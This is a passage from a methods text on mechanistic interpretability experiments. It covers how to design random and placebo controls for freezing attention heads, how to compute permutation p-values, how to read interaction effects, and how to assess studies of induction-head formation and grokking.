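Whether chosen heads differ measurably from random ones can depend on the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared 12 ways of choosing 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. In one test, they forced the chosen heads to attend to a particular part of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets clearly beat its own random sets. In the other test, they stopped the heads from attending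 to the image at all. Two of the chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, far outside the random range, while 250 random sets for each averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.007.

Practice remains uneven. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study from October, used between one and 30 random sets per condition.

### What the random component should share with the chosen one

Experiments usually match random components to the chosen ones at least by layer, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. Attention heads within a layer normally have the same number of weights, so matching parameter count matters mainly when comparing heads with a different kind of component, such as part of a feed-forward layer.

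Gradient norm matters when comparing the effects of freezing two heads during training, but not when comparing the effects of ablating them. With gradient clipping, freezing a random head with a tiny gradient enlarges the other components' steps less than freezing the chosen head does, regardless of what either head computes. Researchers should measure both heads' gradient norms before the freeze and before the circuit forms, because joining the circuit may itself increase a head's gradient.

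Kadir and Sonntag divided heads into five bands by their attention mass on the image, which is the share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens. They drew each random head from the same layer and band as the head it replaced. With this matching, four of the chosen sets beat all 20 of their random sets in the forced-attention test, whereas none had done so when heads were matched by layer alone. Blocking attention to the image gave much the same results with either kind of matching.

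A control can also match the chosen component too closely. In Singh and colleagues' small network, three first-layer heads attend to the previous token. If a researcher freezes one and picks a control with the same attention pattern, the control is another previous-token head. Something similar may have happened in OLMoE, where removing four induction heads cut accuracy from 4.80 per cent to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers also cut it to 1.30 per cent. Xu attributes this to related heads in those layers, though only one random set was drawn, so it could be chance. A control should match the chosen component in any property that could disturb training by itself, but differ in the function under test.

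### Three placebos for a training run

Pruning researchers have trained matched random controls for years. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) keeps the number of remaining weights in each layer but shuffles their positions before training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) reports that in a fully connected network, such shuffling lowered accuracy only when very few weights remained, if at all. As with the convolutional lottery tickets discussed earlier, the exact positions mattered little. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), however, the selected subnetworks consistently beat their shuffled versions. The frozen random router in Smithline and Mascioli's experiments served a similar purpose to these shuffled controls.

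A freezing experiment needs three kinds of control because its result has at least three rival explanations. In the invented example from the beginning, freezing the previous-token head P delays the drop in the loss from step 10,000 to step 14,000.

| Placebo | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Runs the freezing code on P, but lets P learn normally | The code itself has a side effect |
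| Random component | Freezes another first-layer head in the same way | Freezing any head there causes the delay |
| Matched disturbance | Disturbs the whole network until the early loss rises by the same amount | Any equally large setback causes the delay |

In the sham run, P has its own optimiser group with the ordinary learning rate, and the run includes any restart or change of settings used in the frozen run. If the code is deterministic, the sham run should reproduce the ordinary run almost exactly. If its loss drops at step 12,000 instead, half of the apparent effect may come from the code. The sham run can't detect the effect of clipping, which appears only when P's gradient disappears.

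The random component includes that effect, along with the loss of capacity and the noise that an untrained head adds to the residual stream. If freezing the other first-layer heads delays the drop to between 13,500 and 14,500, the delay has little to do with P's role. If it delays the drop only to about 10,500, P's role is a much better explanation.

For the matched disturbance, the researcher could add noise to all the weights and adjust its strength until the loss 500 steps later is as high as in the frozen run. The adjustment should use separate seeds, so that the noise isn't tuned to the final result. While the loss is on its plateau before a phase change, however, freezing P may hardly affect it, and the matched noise would then be almost zero. In that case it is better to match how far the other weights have moved from their values in the ordinary run.

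Epidemiologists call such comparisons negative controls. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends stating in advance which bias a control should detect and in which direction. *Negative controls* warns that a control can show no effect because two biases cancel. For example, freezing a random head could slow the circuit's formation by removing capacity and speed it up by loosening the clipping. Freezing a random head in a run without clipping would separate the two effects.

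### The smallest p-value that random draws allow

The p-value here is the probability that the chosen component would do at least this well if it were no different from the random ones. If b of m random draws match or beat it, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The extra 1 counts the chosen component itself, which would be another random draw if nothing set it apart. Many programs report b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth explain why this is wrong in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), and note that b/m typically understates the p-value by about 1/m.

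With m random draws, p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), even if no draw matches the chosen component. The table also shows how long that many training runs would take at seven minutes each, the time for Singh and colleagues' small network.

| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Time if each draw is a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 2.3 hours |
| 250 | 1/251 = 0.004 | 29 hours |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 = 0.001 | 117 hours |

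Twenty draws are just enough for a single test at the usual 0.05 threshold, but not for several. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The lowest possible corrected p-value is 0.57 with 20 draws and 0.048 with 250, so they ran 250 for the two strongest sets.

Huang's 1,000 draws took almost no compute, because the code averaged single-head effects it had already measured. The same shortcut is risky in training experiments, because heads can compensate for each other during training. Every random set therefore needs its own training run.

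A small network may also have too few components to compare against. In the example, the first layer has only seven other heads, so the smallest possible p is 1/8, or 0.125. Drawing the same heads again doesn't help, because the formula assumes that every draw is different, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes explicit.

More seeds solve this problem. Suppose the researcher trains three networks from different seeds, identifies the previous-token head in each, and finds every time that freezing it causes a longer delay than freezing any of the other seven heads. If the heads were interchangeable, the chance of this would be (1/8)³, or about 0.002. The experiment takes 27 runs, one ordinary and eight frozen for each seed, or a little over three hours. The researcher has to identify the head afresh in each ordinary run. When Xu trained a model with 51 million weights from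 six seeds, the procedure picked a different set of heads for the same task each time. The choice should also rest on the attention pattern in the ordinary run, because it would be circular to pick the head that causes the longest delay and then test whether its delay is unusually long.

Even 20 extra runs may be impractical for larger models. With five random controls, the smallest possible p is 0.17, so reporting all five results is more useful than reporting a p-value. If the delays are normally distributed, a sixth run from the same distribution will fall within about three standard deviations of the first five runs' mean 95 per cent of the time. This rule fails when some runs never form the circuit.

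### Kicks, noise, projection and penalties in grokking

Comparisons between several interventions need matching too. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied what happens before a network suddenly generalises. The study measures how much the order of two training steps matters. From the same weights, it takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step sizes:

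D = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖η · g(A)‖ · ‖η · g(B)‖)

On a loss surface without curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero. D usually rose well before the networks generalised. To test whether this rise helps cause generalisation, Xu retrained networks on two tasks under four interventions. One task was to track the depth of nested brackets, and the other, SCAN, was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The table shows when the networks generalised.

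| Intervention | Brackets, steps | SCAN, steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2,900 | 9,500 to 17,500 |
| Kick: one push along the direction in which the end points differ | 1,500 | Not within the run |
| Noise: repeated pushes at right angles to the gradient | about 40% sooner | 8,500 |
| Projection: removes the gradient outside the main directions of an earlier run | 4,500 | 28,500 |
| Penalty: adds a cost for that part of the gradient | Later | Not within the run |

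Xu concludes that the curvature helps cause generalisation, and that the tasks differ in how sensitive they are to it. The interventions are not matched well enough to support this. The kick happens once, the noise recurs, the projection changes the gradients directly, and the penalty changes the loss. They have no common measure of strength, so the kick may have stopped SCAN networks from generalising just because it was too large for them. Xu also varied the strengths and found steady trends, but increasing the strength of any disturbance could produce such trends.

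The experiment lacks a kick of the same size in a random direction, which would show whether the direction matters. The direction may not matter, since noise in the noise arm sped up the bracket task almost as much as the kick did.

The baselines are uncertain as well. The 2,900-step baseline matches the fastest of three ordinary bracket runs in Xu's learning-rate sweep, and the other two took 4,400 and 7,500 steps. The projection's 4,500 steps are therefore within the normal range, but the kick's 1,500 are below it. On SCAN, Xu reports that noise made generalisation 32 per cent faster than in the fastest ordinary run, but the drop from 9,500 steps to 8,500 is only 11 per cent. In the sweep, ordinary SCAN networks at the same learning rate needed 6,500 to 7,200 steps, fewer than networks given any of the interventions.

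Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), did include a well-matched random control. Every 50 steps, the study pushed the weights either along the commutator direction or by the same amount in a random direction at right angles to it. All 27 runs generalised at around step 3,200, as ordinary runs did, so the experiment gives no sign that the commutator direction has a special effect on that task.

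The same study's control for projection is much weaker. From step 500, the study kept the part of the gradient that lay along 16 main directions of an earlier run and multiplied the rest by 1 − s. At s = 0.75, this delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps. Keeping 16 random directions instead delayed it by under 50 steps, and the study concludes that grokking requires access to the learned directions. But the projection leaves the learned directions intact and weakens all the others, so the longer delay is evidence that grokking depends on directions other than the learned ones.

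The random version was also bound to have little effect. The network has about 290,000 weights, so 16 random directions typically contain √(16/290,000), or 0.7 per cent, of the gradient's length. At s = 0.75, the random projection therefore multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 0.25, and Adam largely cancels constant factors. At the study's β2 of 0.98, a weight with a steady gradient returns to about 90 per cent of its usual speed after 200 steps.

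A fairer placebo would use the main directions of a network trained from another seed and adjust s until both projections change Adam's actual updates by the same amount. This would take little compute, since all of the study's experiments took about nine hours in total on one Apple computer.

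## Combining controls in one experiment

Each control addresses only one objection, so a convincing experiment needs several. The invented experiment on the previous-token head P is a simple case for showing how to combine them. When P was frozen, the loss dropped at step 14,000 instead of step 10,000, and another first-layer head, S (for substitute), took over P's role. The claim to test is that learning in P determines when the induction circuit forms.

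### Question, outcome and arms

The causal question is how much later the circuit forms if P stays frozen at its initial weights than if P learns, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The claim that P sets when the circuit forms also implies that slowing P's learning should delay the circuit, and that supplying P's finished attention pattern from the start should make it form earlier.

The outcome measure shouldn't depend on which heads carry the circuit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports that one head's induction score in the 160-million-weight Pythia model fell by 0.26 as other heads apparently took over its role. Tracking only that head would have made this shift look like a loss of the circuit. It is safer to track whichever second-layer head best separates the correct label from the wrong one. The circuit counts as formed once that head's attention difference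 exceeds 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps. Every run lasts 60,000 steps, and a run without a circuit is recorded as "later than 60,000", not as 60,000.

| Treatment in the first layer | Expected result if P's learning sets the time |
|---|---|
| None | Reference |
| Two control heads frozen | Little delay |
| P and one control head frozen | Clear delay |
| S and one control head frozen | Little delay |
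| P and S frozen | Longest delay |
| P at a third of its learning rate | Short delay |
| P at a tenth of its learning rate | Longer delay |
| P's attention clamped to the previous token | Earlier formation |
| P's attention clamped to an unrelated pattern | No earlier formation |

Control heads are first-layer heads without a previous-token pattern in the ordinary run. Four of the arms each freeze two heads, so they remove the same number of weights from training.

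All arms with the same seed start from the same weights and see the data in the same order. The researcher picks P from the attention patterns in the ordinary run, and S from a pilot run with P frozen and the data in a different order. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that networks branching from the same early checkpoint can reach different solutions even when only the training noise differs. The researcher therefore has to check that S still replaces P in the main runs.

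If repeated runs of one arm have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, the difference between two arms with ten seeds each has a standard error of √2 · 10 / √10, or 4.5 per cent. An interaction combines four arms, so its standard error is √4 · 10 / √10, or 6.3 per cent. Estimating it as precisely as a simple difference would take twice as many seeds. The nine arms and the pilots total 100 runs, which take roughly 23 hours at about 14 minutes per 60,000-step run.

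The researcher should write down in advance what would refute the claim, for example that any delay under 15 per cent is too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval for P's delay, relative to two frozen control heads, lies below 15 per cent, P's learning doesn't determine when the circuit forms. If freezing P and S together still causes a long delay, the circuit can't form until some head learns the previous-token step, but that head doesn't have to be P. If supplying P's pattern doesn't make the circuit form earlier, that step wasn't delaying it.

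Clamping one previous-token head changed the timing only a little in Singh and colleagues' experiment, so the claim would probably fail on sequences with only two labelled examples. It has a better chance on sequences with 30.

### Freezing P, its substitute, or both

These invented averages show the steps until the circuit forms. Control heads bring the number of frozen heads to two in every cell.

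| Invented data | S learns | S frozen |
|---|---|---|
| P learns | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| P frozen | 14,000 | 26,000 |

The interaction is the effect of freezing S when P is frozen, minus its effect when P learns:

(26,000 − 14,000) − (10,300 − 10,000) = 11,700 steps

Freezing S delays the circuit by 300 steps when P can learn and by 12,000 when P is frozen. S matters little in ordinary training but compensates when P is frozen, taking over much of its role. The 4,000-step delay from freezing P alone therefore understates how much the circuit depends on previous-token learning. If a third head takes over in the last cell, where both P and S are frozen, even 26,000 steps is an underestimate.

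When training time is measured in steps, an interaction can also appear because two unrelated delays multiply. If each freeze lengthens training by 40 per cent, training takes 10,000 steps with no freeze, 14,000 with either freeze alone and 19,600 with both, which gives an interaction of 1,600 steps without any compensation. Comparing ratios avoids this problem. In this example the joint slowdown is 1.4 · 1.4, the product of the separate slowdowns, whereas in the table it is 1.8 times the product of the separate slowdowns.

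A floor on how early the circuit can form can also create an interaction. Suppose the second layer is never ready before step 10,000, and the previous-token step is ready at 6,000 in the ordinary case, 9,000 with either head frozen and 12,000 with both frozen. The circuit then forms at 12,000 with both heads frozen and at 10,000 in the other cases. The interaction is 2,000 steps, even though freezing each head delays the previous-token step by 3,000 and freezing both delays it by 6,000. Logging previous-token attention in the first layer would show that these delays add up.

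Ceilings can hide compensation or create a false appearance of it. If the runs in the table had stopped at step 15,000, and the researcher had entered 15,000 for the last cell, the interaction would have shrunk to 700. A false appearance can arise when the measure is final accuracy. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are 6 in the ordinary network, 3.5 with either head frozen and 1 with both frozen. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but the accuracies are 99.8, 97.1, 97.1 and 73.1 per cent. Each single freeze lowers accuracy by less than 3 points and the joint freeze lowers it by 27, which looks like compensation but comes from the limit at 100 per cent.

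*What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-by-two experiment with almost no interaction. The researchers gave a language model extra training on 512 facts that it could recall in isolation but not in natural text. One treatment taught the facts again, and the other taught the model to use them in context. When an arm left out a treatment, the researchers trained on matched control facts instead, much as control heads fill the empty places here. The loss on the facts in natural text fell by 0.894 with neither treatment, 0.971 with only the first, 1.201 with only the second and 1.294 with both. The interaction is 0.016, so the treatments helped almost independently.

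### Equal steps, equal loss and tuned learning rates

The same runs can lead to different conclusions depending on where the researcher compares them. The results below are invented, and "strength" means the attention difference that defines the circuit.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Free to differ | P learns | P frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 12,000 | Updates and data seen | Loss | Strength 0.95 | Strength 0.05 |
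| Loss of 0.35 | Overall prediction error | Updates and data seen | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.5 |
| Best learning rate for each | Effort spent on tuning | Learning rate | Forms at 7,000 | Forms at 9,100 |

The main comparison should be between networks trained for the same number of steps, which measures the total effect of freezing P under one recipe. The effect disappears when networks are compared at equal loss, because the loss in this task falls when the circuit forms, so adjusting for loss means adjusting for the outcome. If the loss is roughly ln 2 · (1 − strength), then any two networks with the same loss have about the same circuit strength, whatever the researcher did to them.

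In a language model, matching the losses removes only part of the effect. Suppose that freezing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at a given step, entirely through worse copying. Matching compares the frozen model with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary model that has the same loss. If worse copying accounts for 0.15 of that checkpoint's extra loss and everything else accounts for the other 0.15, the copying gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15. The frozen model also appears better at everything else, but only because it has trained for longer.

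Comparing models at equal loss is more useful when the ability under study contributes little to the loss. In the BERT experiments on syntactic attention, this comparison helped to show that the grammar deficit was not just general damage. It can also measure how much data a method saves. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on selected text early in the run, and it reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

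Separate tuning shows whether the delay persists when each network trains at its own best learning rate. In the table, the delay falls from 40 to 30 per cent, so part of it came from a shared rate that suited the ordinary network better. The researcher should tune both arms over the same candidate rates, using seeds that are not in the final comparison. Tuning can also reduce a real effect, since a higher rate may help S take over sooner.

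### Suppressing copying through the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed induction while leaving every weight trainable. They trained language models with a billion weights on ordinary text, but left a token out of the loss if it completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the context. Once "New York" has appeared, for example, predicting "York" after the next "New" doesn't count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

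The lower rows of the table cover 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer, such as a country's capital, rather than pick it from a list. Each prompt contained five worked examples.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% for induction attention | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Picking the first of five listed items | 95.6% | 17.1% |
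| Word forms and meanings (4 tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Translating words (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Factual knowledge (11 tasks) | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Judging whole passages or questions (3 tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |

Most of these abilities survived, including past tenses, plurals, translation and factual recall. Performance fell sharply on picking items out of the prompt and on classifying news and sentiment. Şahin and colleagues argue that the ordinary model got many classification answers by copying a label from the examples. When no example carried the correct label, the ordinary model's average on the three passage tasks fell to 4.7 per cent, while the masked model's rose to 18.1. That supports their explanation, but the second test puts a model that copies labels at a disadvantage, because any label it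 copies will be wrong.

Their placebo skipped the same number of positions, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the placebo model repeated random tokens with 93.5 per cent accuracy, so having fewer training targets did not cause the masked model's failure to copy. The placebo model's validation loss was 2.70, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the masked one. Matching the masked and ordinary models by loss would pair the masked model with a very early ordinary checkpoint, even though the masked model's loss is high largely because it doesn't copy.

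The mask removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the current pair of tokens is new, so copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the first token always gives the wrong answer. Six of the ten heads with the strongest induction attention in the masked model lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. A useful control would also mask the positions where copying is possible but wrong, and compare that run with one that uses a random mask of the same size.

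The result shows that many abilities can develop without the phase change and with much weaker copying. They may still need some induction, since the masked model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random tokens. A stricter mask, which also covered similar tokens, cut that accuracy by 89 per cent and lowered the average on the 34 tasks to 10.9 per cent. But it skipped 52.5 per cent of the tokens, while the random mask skipped only as many as the milder mask did. The lower average could therefore come from weaker induction or from losing so much other training.

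One of their tests bears directly on the claim about P. They inserted the output of an early layer with previous-token heads, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000, into the untrained network. The highest induction-attention score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. With previous-token information, some untrained heads therefore start with slightly more induction attention, but nothing close to a working circuit.

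### Smeared keys and changes to the data

Olsson and colleagues made induction circuits easier to form by using blended keys, which they call smeared keys, and in-context learning appeared earlier. This result and the masking result may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues used the drop in loss between early and late tokens. When Şahin and colleagues computed such a drop only at positions that copying can't predict, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared. Together, the studies suggest that copying appears earlier when induction circuits are easier to form, but that many other abilities can develop before copying does.

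Researchers can also influence a circuit by changing the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan estimated which training samples most strengthened a particular head in small Pythia models. They duplicated these samples or ignored their gradients, changing at most a tenth of the samples in the period when the head forms. Duplicating the samples sped up the formation of induction heads and ignoring their gradients slowed it, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so the selected samples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed.

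In-context learning changed along with the induction heads, which Chen, Luo and Pan call direct causal evidence of a link. They again measure in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, so the evidence mainly concerns copying. Many of the influential samples were repetitive LaTeX or XML, which could also train other components to use earlier text. The method also can't isolate one head, because samples chosen for one induction head strengthened the others too.

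*Patterning* reweighted induction tokens in the loss, using weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 with four seeds each. Networks trained with a weight of 4 often formed three induction heads, while ordinary networks formed one or two. A weight of 0 also changed how the network's heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the single runs compared, every altered weighting raised the loss on ordinary text. The experiment had no arm that applied the same weights to randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't separate the effect of choosing induction tokens from the effect of reweighting in general.

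Reordering the training examples keeps the overall training data the same. In smaller models, Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained on the same examples in different orders. Starting with examples that exercised the previous-token and matching steps together, then concentrating on matching, worked better than mixing the two kinds throughout or reversing the order. But the order also determines the learning rate applied to each example, so a reordering experiment needs a check with a constant learning rate.

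Removing data can have even wider effects. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which deleting some people's personal information from the training set made a model memorise more of what remained. A researcher who deletes repetitive text to delay induction should therefore also test abilities unrelated to induction.

### Different side effects, one conclusion

Freezing P removes trainable weights and leaves a random head in place, while slowing P keeps the weights trainable. Clamping P supplies the pattern but prevents the head from doing anything else. Smeared keys leave every head free but change the architecture. Reweighting the data avoids these changes but alters what else the network learns.

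If freezing and slowing P delay the circuit, and clamping and smeared keys make it form earlier, general damage can't explain all four results. An alternative explanation would need a separate side effect for each intervention, and two of these would have to speed up learning. The argument is weaker if the interventions share a side effect. For example, freezing and slowing could both change how much gradient clipping limits the other heads, so getting the same result from both adds little evidence unless clipping is off.

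An intervention can also fail to suppress what it targets. Şahin and colleagues first penalised the induction attention pattern, but the network learned to copy from a neighbouring position instead. They also tried resetting every head whose induction score passed 0.3, and the network formed about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary one. Both networks still trained on text that rewarded copying, so other weights could learn to do it. Researchers should therefore measure copying ability as well as the targeted attention pattern.

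### Which controls to run first

The table orders the controls roughly by cost, given that the researcher already has an ordinary run and one with P frozen.

| Control | Extra cost | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down outcomes and refuting results | None | Choosing the measure that happens to fit |
| Logging weights, update sizes and clipping | Almost none | Treating a head as frozen when it is shrinking |
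| Searching all heads in saved checkpoints | No new training | Missing a substitute |
| Sham run | One run per seed | Blaming P for a side effect of the code |
| Frozen control heads | One or more runs per seed | Treating any delay as specific to P |
| Freezing S, alone and with P | Two runs per seed | Mistaking compensation for unimportance |
| Slowing and clamping P, with a placebo clamp | Four runs per seed | Mistaking general damage for P's contribution |
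| Borrowed weights for P | One run per donor, plus the donors | Confusing P's learning with the value at which it is frozen |
| Tuning each arm separately | Five or more runs per arm and tuning seed | Comparing a well-tuned network with a badly tuned one |
| Several widths and parametrisations | The whole experiment again for each | Mistaking a change of regime for a missing circuit |
| Loss masking in a billion-weight model | About 576 GPU-hours per run | Relying on a result that holds only in toy networks |

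With five runs per seed, the best set is probably the ordinary run and the four runs that freeze two heads each. These runs address the two most likely mistakes, which are treating a general delay as specific to P and overlooking S. A sixth run should be the clamp on P, because only that run can show the circuit forming earlier than usual. Tuning becomes urgent when the delay is small or the loss is unstable, and extra widths matter most when the researcher wants to apply the result to larger models.
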